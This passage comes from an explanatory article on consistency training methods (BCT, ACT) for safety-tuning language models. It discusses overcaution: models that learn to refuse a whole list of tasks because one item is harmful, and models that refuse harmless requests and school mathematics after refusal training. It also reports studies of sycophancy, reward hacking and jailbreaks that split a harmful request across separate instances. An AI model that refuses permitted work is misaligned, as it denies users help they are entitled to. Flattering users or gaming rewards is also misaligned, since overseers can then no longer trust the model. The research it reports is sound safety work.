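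Irpan and colleagues warned that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text might learn to ignore too much, though their own tests found little sign of this. Han and colleagues found stronger evidence. Qwen3-4B's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 84% to 45% with BCT and to 68% with the new method. BCT also cut GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics score from 91% to 7%. These BCT runs made five to nine passes over the training data, compared with one in the original study, so heavier training may explain some of these drops.

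*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), an October re-test of sycophancy training, similarly found that the model follows hints less often but doesn't learn which ones deserve attention. This matters for composite requests because the text around the harmful part may be work that the user needs.

### The legitimate items in a list

Some of the original training data consisted of composite requests. Suppose a list contains 20 tasks and the twelfth is harmful. The plain version is the twelfth task alone, which the model refuses. BCT then trains the model to give that same refusal to the whole list, so in these examples it learns to leave the other 19 tasks undone. Refusing everything is right when the request is inseparable, as with translating the blackmail letter, but a harmful task in a list can usually be separated from the rest.

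Irpan and colleagues didn't measure this effect. Their judge recorded whether the model fulfilled a dangerous request or refused a harmless one. A model that refused all 20 tasks would count as safe, just like one that declined only the twelfth and did the rest. The tests for needless refusals used only entirely harmless prompts.

Newer scoring doesn't necessarily fill the gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that most benchmarks handle mixed answers badly, and it gives separate scores for how far an answer legitimises harm and how far it enables harm. A clear refusal gets the best score on both, even if it leaves legitimate work undone.

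There is some evidence that models trained to refuse harmful requests also learn to refuse the harmless parts of them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests, then removed the harm from those requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before this training, an open Llama 3 model stripped of its safety training refused 4% of the harmless versions. Afterwards, it refused 100%. It still refused 71% when ordinary helpful examples carried 80% of the weight in training.

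Harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones worked much better than ordinary ones. Replacing about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 of these cut refusals of school mathematics problems from 96% to 1%, although the success rate of attacks on one benchmark rose from 1% to 8%. A model that refuses nearly all school mathematics has had unusually severe training, so the size of the effect won't carry over to BCT. But the result suggests that training should also include the same list without its harmful item, paired with a complete answer.

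ACT may allow more partial help than BCT because it doesn't prescribe the words of a refusal. In one published example, the user asks Gemini to play a boastful expert and explain how to extract an ingredient for an illegal drug. The model refuses outright after BCT, but after ACT it stays in character, warns about the dangers and gives no instructions. Irpan and colleagues observed such answers more often with ACT, but they didn't score their quality.

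A developer could also choose a different plain version. For the customer list and the phishing email, there are at least three options:

- The email request alone produces a refusal, which teaches the model to decline both tasks.
- The sorting request alone produces a sorted list, which teaches the model to drop the email without mentioning it.
- Both requests, with an added instruction to do the safe part and openly decline the rest, produce the desired answer if the model follows the instruction reliably.

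Han and colleagues used something like the last option for a different problem. They gave the frozen model a relevant safety fact and told it to answer helpfully, include the warning and not refuse to engage. The model in training saw only the user's question. In their published example, the user asks for a toddler's snack made with whole cherry tomatoes, and the trained model declines to give the recipe, then explains the choking hazard. Even careful instructions to the frozen model may not prevent refusals in the trained one.

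Training can also match only how often the harmful outcome occurs. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a chosen outcome equally frequent with and without the added text. If the outcome were writing the phishing email, every answer without the email would earn the same reward, so training wouldn't favour either sorting the list or refusing to sort it.

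So far, the evidence for this method comes from tests of sycophancy in two small models. In the October re-test, the trained model still switched to the suggested answer on about 35% of questions, compared with about 14% in the original experiment.

### Harm that has no plain version

All these methods need a prompt to which the model already responds well, because otherwise they can reinforce bad behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to models deliberately trained to misbehave. Training usually reduced reward hacking, but each method reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it worse. Irpan and colleagues avoided this risk by discarding every harmful request that the model answered without the disguise.

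That filter can't help when the harmful part is never stated. In the unfinished programs, the model infers from the code that it has to write toxic text, so removing the program leaves no request. A developer could write the missing request by hand, but the model doesn't always refuse direct requests for such data. Training it to copy the refusals it does give would also stop it from helping people with a good reason to test a classifier.

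If the harm arises only in combination, removing either part leaves a harmless request. The potter's address and her travel dates are each fine to publish, so the model would help with either one alone. Training it to respond the same way to both together would teach it to allow the dangerous combination.

A developer who knows about the danger can write a plain version of the request that states it. For the spa booking, this could be the same instruction with an added sentence about the client's pregnancy and the water temperature. Fu and colleagues' fragmented requests already have plain versions, and the two safety-trained models they tested answered all of them safely. The model would then have to learn to make the connection itself when the request doesn't state it.

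Han and colleagues' work with safety facts is an early test of this. On questions from safety domains left out of the training, their method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and about as well on the third. But each training example gave the model the whole question, so learning to connect facts wouldn't help if an attacker divided those facts among separate instances, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.
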